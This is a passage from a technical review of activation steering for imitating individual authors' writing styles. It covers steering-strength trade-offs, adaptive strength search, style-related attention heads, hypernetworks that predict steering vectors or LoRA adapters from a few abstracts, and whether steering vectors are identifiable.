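5. Keep the components whose descriptions fit new outputs, are relevant to the positive texts and don't duplicate one another.

The researchers applied this to a vector that leads from safe to unsafe answers. Some of its components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. An experimenter could edit an author's vector in the same way, removing unwanted components, such as the one for gardening or the one for human text in general, and keeping the rest.

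The method would need some changes. Hiramatsu and colleagues filter out components partly because some may capture only subtle shifts of style or tone, but a study of authorship needs those shifts. The method also requires a lot of text. They drew 8,192 prompts with answers from each dataset, while 16 Reddit comments of 30 tokens each provide only 480 activations. It would be more realistic to train the autoencoder once on text by many authors, then describe a new author by the strength of each component. Zhang and colleagues suggested something similar, a sparse combination of vectors for each user.

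Existing autoencoders might also contain useful directions. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) trained autoencoders with 82,944 features and looked for features that were consistently active when a model showed a recurring habit in the books it wrote. This work is exploratory and concerns a model's habits. To find features for human authors' habits, researchers would need to search with those authors' texts and then test whether steering with the features reproduces the habits.

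Computing principal components is simpler than training an autoencoder. An experimenter could compute one vector for each of several hundred authors and subtract their average to remove what they all share. The leading components of the remainder would be the main ways in which the authors differ. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that these may be hard to name. Their first component was nearly the same in all three models, but the second differed in one model and the third varied more, and the researchers put question marks after their labels for the third.

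Components without clear names would make it harder for a drafting assistant to soften a user's tone while keeping their syntax. Imitating an author doesn't require names. The author could be represented by a short list of numbers, one for each component. A small writing sample might be enough to estimate these numbers, provided that the author differs from other writers in the same ways as the people whose texts produced the components.

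## Choosing how strongly and where to intervene

Once an experimenter has a vector for an author, they still have to choose the steering strength α and which part of the model to apply the vector to. Both choices affect how much of the author's style appears in a rewrite and how much of the source's meaning the rewrite keeps.

### The trade-off between style and meaning

Tran and colleagues rewrote their Reddit development data with Llama 3.2 3B at ten fixed steering strengths, using the four merged aspects of A3S. In the results selected here, the StyleCAV and LUAR scores are plain cosine similarities between the rewrite and the exemplar. SBERT measures how much of the source's meaning the rewrite keeps, and METEOR measures how much of the source's wording it keeps.

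| α | StyleCAV | LUAR | SBERT | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.196 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.591 |
| 0.1 | −0.220 | 0.118 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.910 | 0.759 |
| 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.247 | 0.761 | 0.612 |
| 0.7 | 0.344 | 0.312 | 0.600 | 0.412 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.139 |

Between 0.3 and 0.5, StyleCAV rises by 0.239 and SBERT falls by 0.149, so the output gains style but loses some meaning. Above 0.5, both scores fall, and by 0.9 the output has little to do with the source.

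In the table, weak steering preserves meaning better than no steering, which is odd. Judging by the METEOR scores, weakly steered rewrites seem to reuse more of the source's words, so the SBERT score at 0.3 may be high partly because the model changes less. It is unclear why weak steering would have this effect.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar curve for personas. As steering strength increased, the target trait grew stronger, peaked and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. A few formatting and style traits were exceptions and benefited from stronger steering, possibly because a text can keep features such as bullet points even when it no longer makes sense.

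The effect of α = 0.5 is specific to this experiment because it depends on how many layers A3S steers. In Llama, A3S adds a vector at each of 11 layers (8 to 18), and each addition stays in the residual stream. If the vectors were identical, the total added after layer 18 would be 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 times one vector. In Qwen, A3S steers 21 layers, so the same α would add nearly twice as much.

### Why LUAR keeps rising

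Unlike StyleCAV, LUAR is highest at α = 0.9, where almost none of the meaning is left. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a result that helps explain this. Transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each part of a layer uses it, and again before the tokens are scored. When α is very large, the added vector makes up nearly all of the activation, so rescaling shrinks everything else to almost nothing. The token scores then depend only on the vector, whatever the prompt.

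Suppose two source texts have the perpendicular activations (1, 2) and (2, −1), and we add α times the vector (1, −1) to both.

| α | First text | Second text | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (3, −2) | 0.50 |
| 4 | (5, −2) | (6, −5) | 0.95 |
| 10 | (11, −8) | (12, −11) | 0.99 |

At α = 10, the model barely distinguishes the two texts, so its output will be much the same for both. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered with a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

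An author's vector is computed from the exemplar, so as the output keeps less of the source text, it probably takes on more of the exemplar's features, including its subject matter. This raises LUAR scores more than StyleCAV scores, because LUAR controls for topic less strictly. This explanation is a conjecture, since the sweep doesn't report how many words the outputs share with the exemplar. It also doesn't compare the outputs with other authors' exemplars, which would show whether LUAR simply gives garbled text a high similarity score with any untidy Reddit user's comments.

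Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived the effect of moderate strengths in a simplified model where each concept is a set of tokens. As α grows, most of the target concept's tokens become more probable, peak and then decline, while a few keep rising until they have nearly all the probability. They saw the same pattern in real language models. If the target concept were an author's style, moderate steering would favour many of the author's preferred words, while strong steering would repeat a few of them.

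The damage to the model's general predictions grows with the square of α when α is small, so doubling a small α causes about four times as much damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore suggest first finding the largest strength at which the output hasn't clearly degenerated. Below that strength, they suggest choosing the value that makes the concept most evident while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. In the Reddit sweep, requiring an SBERT of at least 0.75 would select α = 0.5, and requiring at least 0.85 would select α = 0.4, where StyleCAV is 0.307.

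### Hybrid Adaptive Search

A single steering strength α for all texts is a compromise, because the best strength can differ from text to text. Suppose text A has a style score of 0.5 at α = 0.3 and 0.3 at α = 0.6, while text B scores 0.2 at α = 0.3 and 0.5 at α = 0.6. The average score is 0.35 if both texts use α = 0.3, 0.40 if both use α = 0.6, and 0.50 if each uses the strength that suits it better. A3S searches for a separate α for each text with a procedure called Hybrid Adaptive Search.

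The search rejects a strength outright if the end of the output repeats the passage just before it. It also rejects outputs that reach the length limit (256 tokens for Reddit) when the model gives less than a 10% probability to stopping there. For the remaining strengths it computes

score = α × length of output / (1 + penalty)

where the penalty compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering:

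penalty = w₁ × cross-entropy + w₂ × KL divergence − w₃ × entropy of the steered probabilities

A penalty above 5 also means rejection. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the unsteered probabilities, so the first two terms both largely measure how far steering has moved the model from its usual predictions. The last term lowers the penalty when the steered model spreads its probability over many tokens, which discourages endless repetition but not gibberish.

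The search then runs as follows:

1. Calibration. For one text, try the middle of the range from 0 to 1. If the output is acceptable, continue in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. Seven tries narrow the range to less than 0.01.
2. Local search. For each new text, start from the average of the strengths chosen so far. If the output is acceptable, raise α in steps of 0.05 until it fails, then go back a step. If it isn't, lower α until it is.
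3. Refinement. Look within 0.05 on either side for the strength with the highest score.

The score does not measure style. Its formula assumes that stronger steering brings the text closer to the author, but this did not hold above 0.5 in the sweep on StyleCAV. The penalty also discourages departures from the base model's usual predictions, even though imitating an unusual author requires them.

The formula also rewards length. With a penalty of 0.5, a 20-token output at α = 0.5 scores 0.5 × 20/1.5 = 6.7, and a 30-token output at α = 0.4 scores 8, so the search would prefer the longer text despite its weaker steering. This bias has little effect in practice because the score only decides the last adjustment of up to 0.05. The rejection tests mostly determine the strength, and the procedure amounts to steering as strongly as possible before the text breaks down. On the Reddit test, the outputs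 averaged 0.88 times the length of the source with Llama and 1.26 times with Qwen.

The search still worked better than any fixed strength in the sweep, reaching a StyleCAV of 0.480 with an SBERT of 0.694. A fixed α of 0.6 gave almost the same SBERT (0.689) but a StyleCAV of only 0.385. Presumably the rejection tests tend to stop the search near the point where StyleCAV peaks. A full binary search for every text took about a third longer and did worse on both measures (0.459 and 0.639).

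The search can be used with steering methods other than A3S, and Tran and colleagues also applied it to two of them with Qwen. The StyleCAV figures here appear to be Towards scores, not plain cosines.

| Vector | StyleCAV, α = 0.5 | StyleCAV, search | SBERT, α = 0.5 | SBERT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target style minus other styles (Konen and colleagues) | 0.511 | 0.522 | 0.485 | 0.720 |
| Exemplar minus neutral paraphrase | 0.692 | 0.712 | 0.779 | 0.801 |
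| A3S | 0.704 | 0.756 | 0.819 | 0.848 |

Every method improved on both measures. A3S led the single neutral contrast on StyleCAV by only 0.012 at a fixed strength, but by 0.044 with the search. Most of its advantage in this comparison therefore depends on choosing the strength well, which takes about six more model calls per text.

Some other methods do adjust the strength to the text being steered. Dynamic Activation Composition resets it at every token according to how much steering changes the predictions. Adaptive Activation Steering, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes it, uses a probe to estimate how much of the target concept the current activation contains, and steers harder when the estimate is low. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens steering when an activation already points in the desired direction. It also reduces the strength,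 to zero if necessary, for prompts unlike the examples used to build the vector. A drafting assistant could use such a rule to avoid exaggerating the style of a draft that already sounds like its user, or to leave a legal notice alone if all the user's examples are chatty emails.

### Detecting text that has fallen apart

A rewrite can pass all of A3S's tests and still be badly damaged. In one example, the source argues that the football manager José Mourinho clearly thinks Wayne Rooney can still play an important part at the club. The steered version reads "you're assuming roonee is on the market lol no u r soooo wrong lol". It doesn't repeat itself or run on, but it omits Mourinho and the whole argument. Another rewrite changed "semantics" to "sems".

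Standard benchmarks can miss severe damage to a model's writing. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist). GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how strongly it showed the persona. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucinating, even at steering strengths that made the models' written answers incoherent.

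One likely reason is that small errors accumulate in a long text. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a one-token answer is intact 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer is intact only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

Two other common checks were little better at detecting incoherence. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the unsteered model, had no clear relation to coherence. A word repeated fifty times soon becomes predictable, so incoherent text can have low perplexity. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only at higher strengths than those at which coherence collapsed. Coherence collapsed at lower strengths when steering amplified a persona than when it suppressed one, so an unusual author may be harder to imitate coherently than a bland one.

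Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, faced this problem over thousands of passages. In their art installation, Llama 3.2 3B continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* from its own output while steering moves the text between calm and storm. A probe trained on one artist's ratings of Conrad's paragraphs estimates the intensity of each passage from the model's activations. The researchers also had a language model rate coherence, because the probe alone could have scored incoherent text as the most intense part of the storm.

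They also trained a second probe to recognise degenerate passages. With the longest context they tried, discarding the passages it flagged left a third to a half as many that a language model classified as degenerate. But this also weakened control. In runs with one step per paragraph of the novella, the correlation between intended and measured intensity fell from 0.96 to 0.79. Constantly steering away from degenerate text did no better than leaving the model alone. A3S could use a similar filter by generating rewrites at several strengths and discarding the broken ones, but the filter would need to be trained not to flag an author's own bad spelling.

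### Where a probe reads style and where steering works

Researchers often use probing to choose which layers to steer. Zhang and colleagues found that probing and steering both worked best in the middle to later layers. When Tran and colleagues used aspect vectors to tell authors apart, accuracy for perspective and tone peaked between layers 10 and 20. They cite this as support for steering the middle layers, but they report no comparison of rewrites steered at different layers.

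A layer that is good for reading an attribute may be poor for changing it. Wei and colleagues chose layers for these two tasks separately. Their intensity probe reads the final layer, where its predictions were most accurate (a rank correlation of 0.67 with the artist's ratings). To choose layers for steering, they generated text at many combinations of layer and strength and scored it for intensity and coherence.

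The best layers for probing and for steering could differ because the residual stream accumulates information from layer to layer. A probe at the final layer can use everything that the earlier layers have added. But no later layers process a vector added there, so, apart from the final rescaling, it raises the scores of the same tokens by the same amounts at every position. It could make "upon" more frequent, but it would raise the word's score as much in the middle of a phrase as at the start of one. A vector added at a middle layer passes through further layers, whose output depends on the surrounding text, so it can have different effects at different points in a sentence. At a very early layer, the model may not yet have combined the tokens into anything that represents style, and there are more later layers that could cancel the change.

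The layers where steering works also depend strongly on the concept, as *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found, although earlier studies often used the same few layers for every concept. A3S steers the same layers for every aspect, but syntax and figurative language may well need different ones.

### Style Modulation Heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering damages text because the residual stream mixes everything the model has computed so far, and a vector taken from it picks up noise unrelated to the persona. They looked for the components that produce the persona in the first place. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which collects information from earlier tokens in its own way, and the layer adds the sum of their outputs to the residual stream. The search for the relevant heads went as follows:

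1. Have the model answer 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede a conversation. For humour, one prompt tells the model to answer like a stand-up comedian, and its counterpart asks for a professional assistant who doesn't try to entertain.
2. Take the difference in means, persona minus neutral, for the residual stream at every layer and for the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts.
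3. Compare the residual-stream vectors across layers. Their direction changed gradually at first, then turned sharply after the attention part of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and stayed stable from there on.
4. Check this by steering the output of each part separately. Only these attention layers increased the personas substantially (with layer 19 instead of 20 for hallucination in Qwen).
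5. Score each head in the layer by how much it contributes to the persona vector.

The head contribution score is a dot product:

score of head i = (head i's part of the persona vector) · (persona vector of the whole attention output)

Each head's score is the dot product of its contribution with the whole vector. The contributions add up to the whole vector, so the scores add up to its squared length. If three heads contribute (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the whole vector is (3, 2) and the scores are 11, 3 and −1, which sum to 13 = 3² + 2². The first head accounts for most of the vector, and the third head's contribution points slightly against it.

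In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen's layer 20, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Steering any one of them strengthened the personas, though the most effective head varied by persona.

To compare places to steer, the researchers tried many strengths at each and calculated the average persona rating they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more. These are three of the results for strengthening a persona:

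| Where the vector is added | Humorous, Qwen | Loser, Llama | Hallucinating, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward part | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after the attention part | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Style Modulation Heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| The same, plus heads that oppose the persona | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

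Across six personas to strengthen and six to suppress, steering the attention heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, for which steering the residual stream after attention worked better. The gains varied a lot. For humour in Qwen, steering the heads gave at least twice the rating of steering the residual stream or the whole attention output, but for "loser" in Llama the rating was only 3.2 points higher than with the whole attention output.

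In another test on Qwen, the researchers asked for a persona in the prompt and set the output of high-scoring heads to zero. Persona ratings dropped sharply while coherence and MMLU scores held steady, and zeroing random heads had no such effect. However, the drop came from removing high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn, so the three heads in layer 20 are not the only ones involved. Two larger models, with 12 billion and 30 billion parameters, had high-scoring heads in several layers, which would make those heads harder to isolate.

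This evidence covers six personas that a short instruction can describe, such as "humorous", but no individual authors, whose style may consist largely of slight preferences among common words. The personas also came from system prompts, and attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the three heads may specialise in passing on an instruction about how to behave. An author's vector comes from sample texts without such an instruction, so it may depend on other heads.

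The A3S vectors could be used to test whether the same few attention heads contribute most to style across authors. An experimenter could compute each head's contribution score from an exemplar and its reversed rewrites, then compare the rankings between authors. If the same heads rank highest, steering only those heads should preserve more of the source's meaning than steering the residual stream to the same StyleCAV score.

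## Predicting an intervention from a few examples

StyleVector needs neutral answers to contrast with an author's texts, and A3S needs reversed rewrites, so a model has to write new ones for every author. In a preprint from October 2026, Popp and colleagues trained networks that remove this step. Given three texts by an author, such a network takes a single pass to output either a set of steering vectors or a small change to the base model's parameters.

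### Three abstracts and an outline

The task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper in the style of its first author. The base model, Qwen3-4B, receives a bullet-point outline of the paper's context, methodology, results and conclusion, written by another copy of the model. The only information about the author is three abstracts from their other papers.

The main dataset has 1,232 papers on AI and machine learning by 203 authors. Popp and colleagues set aside one paper per author for validation and one for testing, which left 826 for training. A second test set covers 328 authors who are not in the training data. Each has four papers, three used as examples and one for testing. All the papers in the main set date from 2022 or earlier, so no modern language model wrote the abstracts. Popp and colleagues assume that the first author wrote each abstract. Co-authors often revise abstracts,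 however, so some of the target styles may be a mixture of several people's.

### From extracted vectors to predicted ones

The simplest of the three methods extracts a vector from contrasting texts, much as StyleVector does. The base model writes a neutral abstract for each of the three example papers, using only the paper's outline. The steering vector is the mean activation for the real abstracts minus the mean for the neutral ones, with activations averaged over each abstract's tokens. Popp and colleagues add it at layers 18 to 20 with a strength of 0.875. Because this method needs outlines of the example papers as well as their abstracts, Popp and colleagues treat it as a reference point for the other two. The preprint still has placeholders for the list of strengths tried and the exact point in each layer where the vector is added, so anyone repeating the method will have to guess these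 details.

The second method predicts the vectors:

1. STAR, an existing model trained to recognise authorship, converts each example abstract into 1,024 numbers.
2. A trained layer reduces these to 128, and the average over the three abstracts represents the author.
3. A small network takes those 128 numbers, plus 36 that identify a layer of the base model, and outputs a steering vector of 2,560 numbers for that layer.
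4. The network does this for each of the base model's 36 layers, and the base model writes the abstract with all 36 vectors added.

To train the network, Popp and colleagues gave it three abstracts by an author and added the resulting vectors to the base model's activations as it processed a fourth. They adjusted the network, but not the base model, to make the fourth abstract more probable. The network outputs zeros at first and learns how long each vector should be, so nobody has to choose a steering strength. *HyperSteer* (2025) had already trained a network to predict steering vectors, but from a written instruction instead of examples.

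This training rewards any change that makes the real abstract more probable, including changes that would do so for every author. As with StyleVector, part of the result may therefore be a general shift toward human writing that hardly depends on the three examples.

The third method uses a hypernetwork, which *Parametric Skills* (2026) defines as a neural network that generates the weights of another. Here it generates an adapter of the kind called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by large matrices of weights. As *Zhyper* (2025) explains, LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

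output = Wx + BAx

If A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, the adapter has rank 8. The matrix that computes attention queries in one layer of Qwen3-4B has 4,096 × 2,560 weights, or about 10.5 million. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × 2,560 + 4,096 × 8 = 53,248 weights, about 0.5% as many. Developers normally find A and B by fine-tuning. The hypernetwork instead computes them from the same 128 numbers as the second method, plus a few that identify the layer and the matrix. It produces adapters for the query matrix, which affects which earlier tokens the layer draws on, and the value matrix, which affects what it takes from them. Popp and colleagues use these adapters only at layers 18 to 20.

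### Why an adapter can treat tokens differently

A steering vector adds the same numbers to every token's activation, while an adapter's change, BAx, depends on the activation x. Suppose x has two numbers, the steering vector is (0, 2), and a rank-1 adapter has A = (1, −1) and B = (0, 1). The adapter subtracts the second number of x from the first and adds the result to the second output.

| Activation x | Fixed vector adds | Ax | Adapter adds BAx |
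|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) |
| (2, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (0, 2) | −2 | (0, −2) |

If the second output promotes "however", and Ax is high at the start of a sentence and low elsewhere, the adapter makes the word more likely mainly at the start of sentences, while the fixed vector makes it more likely everywhere. A rank-8 adapter computes eight such quantities and adds a different direction for each, so the direction of the change can vary as well as its size. Real adapters act inside attention, not directly on the residual stream, so their effects are less direct than here.

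An instruction in the prompt can also change a model's activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found this in *Steer Like the LLM* by comparing activations for the same answer with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. They then trained steering vectors whose strength at each token is the larger of 0 and w · h + b, where h is the token's activation and w and b are learned. The resulting intervention is nearly a rank-1 adapter.

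Steering Qwen2.5-7B at one layer with the varying strength gave an average persona score of 83.3 out of 100, compared with 71.6 for a constant strength with the same training objective and level of coherence. Steering at every layer gave 96.8 with the varying strength and 96.1 with the constant one. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute the effect of a constant strength to the appropriate tokens. An adapter may therefore have little advantage over vectors at all 36 layers, at least for an attribute as simple as sycophancy.

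### Imitation and quality

Popp and colleagues compared their methods with three others. The first gives the base model only the outline, and the second adds the three example abstracts to the prompt. The third also includes the examples in the prompt, but fine-tunes a single LoRA adapter on all the training authors together.

In the table, style is the percentage of abstracts that the classifier assigned to the target author. Quality is how often a language model preferred the abstract to the author's real one, and topic is how often it judged that the abstract matched the paper's introduction.

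| System | Style, seen | Quality, seen | Topic, seen | Style, unseen | Quality, unseen | Topic, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 31.0 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 22.9 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Examples in prompt | 28.1 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 18.3 | 90.2 | 99.7 |
| Shared adapter | 49.8 | 38.1 | 95.6 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 97.0 |
| Extracted vector | 34.5 | 94.3 | 97.5 | 26.2 | 95.1 | 98.5 |
| Predicted vectors | 35.0 | 89.6 | 96.1 | 28.4 | 87.5 | 99.4 |
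| Predicted adapter | 36.5 | 91.3 | 97.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 99.4 |
| Real abstract | 53.2 | – | 97.0 | 41.5 | – | 100.0 |

All systems stayed on topic. The shared adapter had by far the highest style accuracy and the lowest quality. Of the three new methods, the predicted adapter did best on style in both sets. On unseen authors, the shared adapter scored 6.1 points higher than the predicted adapter on style but 56.5 points lower on quality, so Popp and colleagues consider the predicted adapter the best compromise.

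The gains from the new methods are small in absolute terms. There was one test abstract per author, so the unsteered model's 31.0% is 63 of 203 abstracts. The extracted vector raised this to 70, the predicted vectors to 71 and the predicted adapter to 74. If the results for the predicted adapter and the unsteered model were independent, the 95% margin of error on their difference would be about 9 percentage points, which is more than the gain of 5.5. On unseen authors, the margin would be about 7 points and the gain is 8.5, so the evidence there is better. The true margins are probably narrower because all systems wrote about the same papers. Popp and colleagues refer to confidence intervals in their results table, but the table doesn't include any.

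The shared adapter's lead on style is much too large to be chance, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The predicted adapter depends on 128 numbers, while the shared adapter works with the full text of the examples and can copy phrases from them. Any technical terms it copies would help the classifier recognise the author.

The quality measure exaggerates how much imitation harms the writing. The judge prefers the base model's default style to human writing almost every time. A perfect imitation would win only about 50% of its comparisons with the author's own abstract, so a system could lose 48 points of "quality" just by succeeding at the task. The shared adapter scored 38.1%, 12 points below a perfect imitation, and Popp and colleagues found frequent repetition in its abstracts, so some of the damage is real. A judge that rated each abstract's fluency on its own would give a better estimate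 of the damage.

### When more layers make steering worse

Popp and colleagues also tried each method at all 36 layers. The extracted vector's style accuracy on the validation papers fell from 36.0% to 2.5%, far below the accuracy from topic alone. They attribute this drop to changes accumulating in the residual stream. Each extracted vector is about a third as long as the activation it changes.

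The way the vectors are built makes this accumulation worse. The activation after layer 20 already contains what layers 1 to 19 added, so the difference extracted at layer 20 includes most of the difference at layer 19. Suppose every layer adds one unit of difference between the author's text and neutral text. The extracted vectors then have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 36. Adding them all gives 666 units, although the author's real text differs by only 36. Adding only those at layers 18 to 20 gives 57 units instead of 20, which is still too much but a far smaller excess.

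Predicted vectors avoid the problem because training accounts for the other vectors' effects. They scored 35.0% for style at all layers and 34.0% at layers 18 to 20, a difference of two abstracts. Restricting them to the three layers raised quality from 89.6% to 97.5%, almost the same as without steering. The predicted adapter did better at three layers on both measures, scoring 36.5% for style and 91.3% for quality, compared with 34.5% and 71.4% at all layers. This may be partly because Popp and colleagues adopted the architecture of Text-to-LoRA, which generates adapters from task descriptions and, as *LatentSkill* (2026) points out, does not explicitly model how the layers it changes interact.

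### Perpendicular vectors with the same score

The extracted and predicted vectors differ in style accuracy by one abstract, but they point in unrelated directions. The average cosine between them was −0.03, −0.05 and −0.04 at layers 18, 19 and 20. Two random vectors of 2,560 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated directions can support style conditioning, and that a method doesn't have to find one particular direction to work.

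The style scores are too coarse to establish this. Both vectors score within eight abstracts of the unsteered model, and two vectors with no effect would also score about the same as each other. Even if both gains are real, the classifier may have recognised different authors for different reasons. One vector might reproduce personal phrases while the other makes all abstracts a little more human. It would help to check whether the two vectors succeed on the same authors, and to compare the abstracts directly using several style embeddings.

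The cosines also compare vectors from different kinds of intervention. The extracted vector acts at three layers, while the predicted vectors in the main results act at all 36. By layer 18, earlier predicted vectors have already changed the activation, so the vector at that layer only has to add the remaining change. Heyman and Vandeputte say of their own methods that steering at a single layer concerns how the model represents an attribute there, while steering at every layer concerns how that representation came about. A fairer test would compare the total change in the activation after layer 20 under each method, or use predicted vectors trained only for layers 18 to 20.

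Perpendicular vectors can also share a useful component. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both add 1 to the first number. If that number controls style, both vectors work for the same reason. Two perpendicular vectors can both have a cosine as high as 0.71 with a third direction. But if the rest of each vector were random, a shared component would make the average cosine between vectors positive over many authors. If each vector had a cosine of 0.3 with the style direction, that average would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The measured averages are slightly negative, so either the shared component is small or the other parts of the vectors tend to oppose each other.

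The extracted vectors also have most of their length in relatively few large numbers, as the base model's activations do, while the predicted vectors spread theirs almost evenly over all 2,560. Cosines depend mainly on the large numbers. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have a cosine of only 0.14, but adding either will have almost the same effect if later layers barely respond to the first number.

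### Effects that converge in later layers

Steering vectors that start in different directions and affect different parts of the activation can still end up having similar effects. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors one layer at a time to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change that the layer 10 vector produced at layer 18 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the vector trained for layer 18. But at the final layer, the average changes caused by any two vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, except for the vector added at that layer.

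*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour. Its vectors for traits such as autonomy, persistence and risk calibration had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.086, but they affected the same general tendency toward agency. A vector built for one trait may therefore mostly change another, so its label may be inaccurate.

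In experiments by Sinii and colleagues, however, some directions worked better than others. They trained two further vectors that had to be perpendicular to the originals at layers 14 and 15, and neither worked as well as the original. If the same measurement showed that extracted and predicted author vectors cause similar changes at the final layer, this would support the view that they produce the same style in different ways.

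### Can a model's output identify a vector?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues more generally that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that a vector in another direction can produce the same outputs.

For a small steering strength α, adding the vector v changes the token scores by approximately αJv. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each token's score responds to each number in the activation. If there is a vector n for which Jn = 0, then

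J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect. Multiplying n by any number gives another vector with that effect, so there are infinitely many.

An example is the toy model with a third number that no token's score depends on. The vectors (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −1) differ only in the third number, so they change every token's score in the same way. They are also perpendicular, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. In such a model, two methods could produce perpendicular vectors that no test on the output could tell apart.

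It is less clear that real models have such directions. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, typically many more rows than the activation has numbers, so there may be no n that gives exactly zero. J also depends on the prompt, and n would need to have no effect whatever the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that the activations for 200 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B vary mainly along 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 200 directions, and a direction in which they rarely vary could still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown the directions with little variation to be the same as those with no effect.

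They also tested five traits, including formality and sentiment, by adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector. This changed the trait scores of the generated texts by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they consider negligible. However, direct measurements showed that the perpendicular vectors changed the token scores substantially. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. The trait classifier may not detect much of what changes.

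Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even further, by 57.8. But replacement both removes one vector and adds another. If these two changes are unrelated, their sizes should combine like the two shorter sides of a right triangle, giving √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9. The measured 57.8 is close to this, so the perpendicular vectors appear to affect the scores about as much as random vectors do.

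In another comparison, they extracted two vectors for each trait, one by difference in means and one as a principal component. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but the texts they produced differed in score by only 0.19 standard deviations. This is hard to reconcile with the approximation in their proof. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing a vector should reverse its effect. Similar scores from two vectors are informative only if both vectors clearly change the score compared with unsteered text.

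### Is the vector the author's style?

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments don't fully support their conclusion, but their logical point still applies to authorship style. If a vector makes a model write more like Madison, some part of the vector must affect how the model writes. That result doesn't show which part, or whether the model uses the same direction when it imitates Madison from a prompt. There may also be other ways to produce the style.

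This hardly matters for a drafting assistant, since any vector that reliably produces the user's style will do. It matters more for claims about how models represent style. For instance, the cosines between the A3S aspect vectors may partly reflect components with little effect on the output. If so, two aspects could appear compatible but interfere in the text, or the reverse.

Several directions may work, but some may work better than others. The choice of contrasting texts made a large difference in the A3S experiments. In Popp and colleagues' own validation tests, a neutral abstract of the same paper gave better results than other authors' abstracts, though by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Popp and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that refining the contrasting texts may only tune an arbitrary choice. They are right that resemblance to another method's vector can't show that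 a new vector works.

A researcher could test whether a vector is specific to an author by extracting two vectors from separate sets of that author's papers and comparing them with each other and with vectors from other authors' papers. Popp and colleagues propose this test but leave it to future work. If two vectors from the same author were no more alike than vectors from different authors, it would be hard to justify calling either one the author's style. A negative result would need careful interpretation, though, because an average over three papers is noisy. Suppose each paper's difference has an author-specific part of length 1 and a random part of length 4. Averaging three papers reduces the random part to 4/√3 = 2.3, and the vector's cosine with the author's true direction is 0.40. Two such vectors would have an expected cosine of about 0.16 with each other, so the test would need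 many authors to detect the similarity. With 100 papers each, the cosine with the true direction would be 0.93, but few people have written that many abstracts.

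## How steering compares with prompting and trained style-transfer models

The easiest way to imitate an author is to put some of their texts in a prompt and ask for more of the same. Steering has to do better than this to be worth using. Another alternative is a small model trained specifically for style transfer. Tran and colleagues compared A3S with both, but their base models are small, so tests of prompting on larger models matter too.

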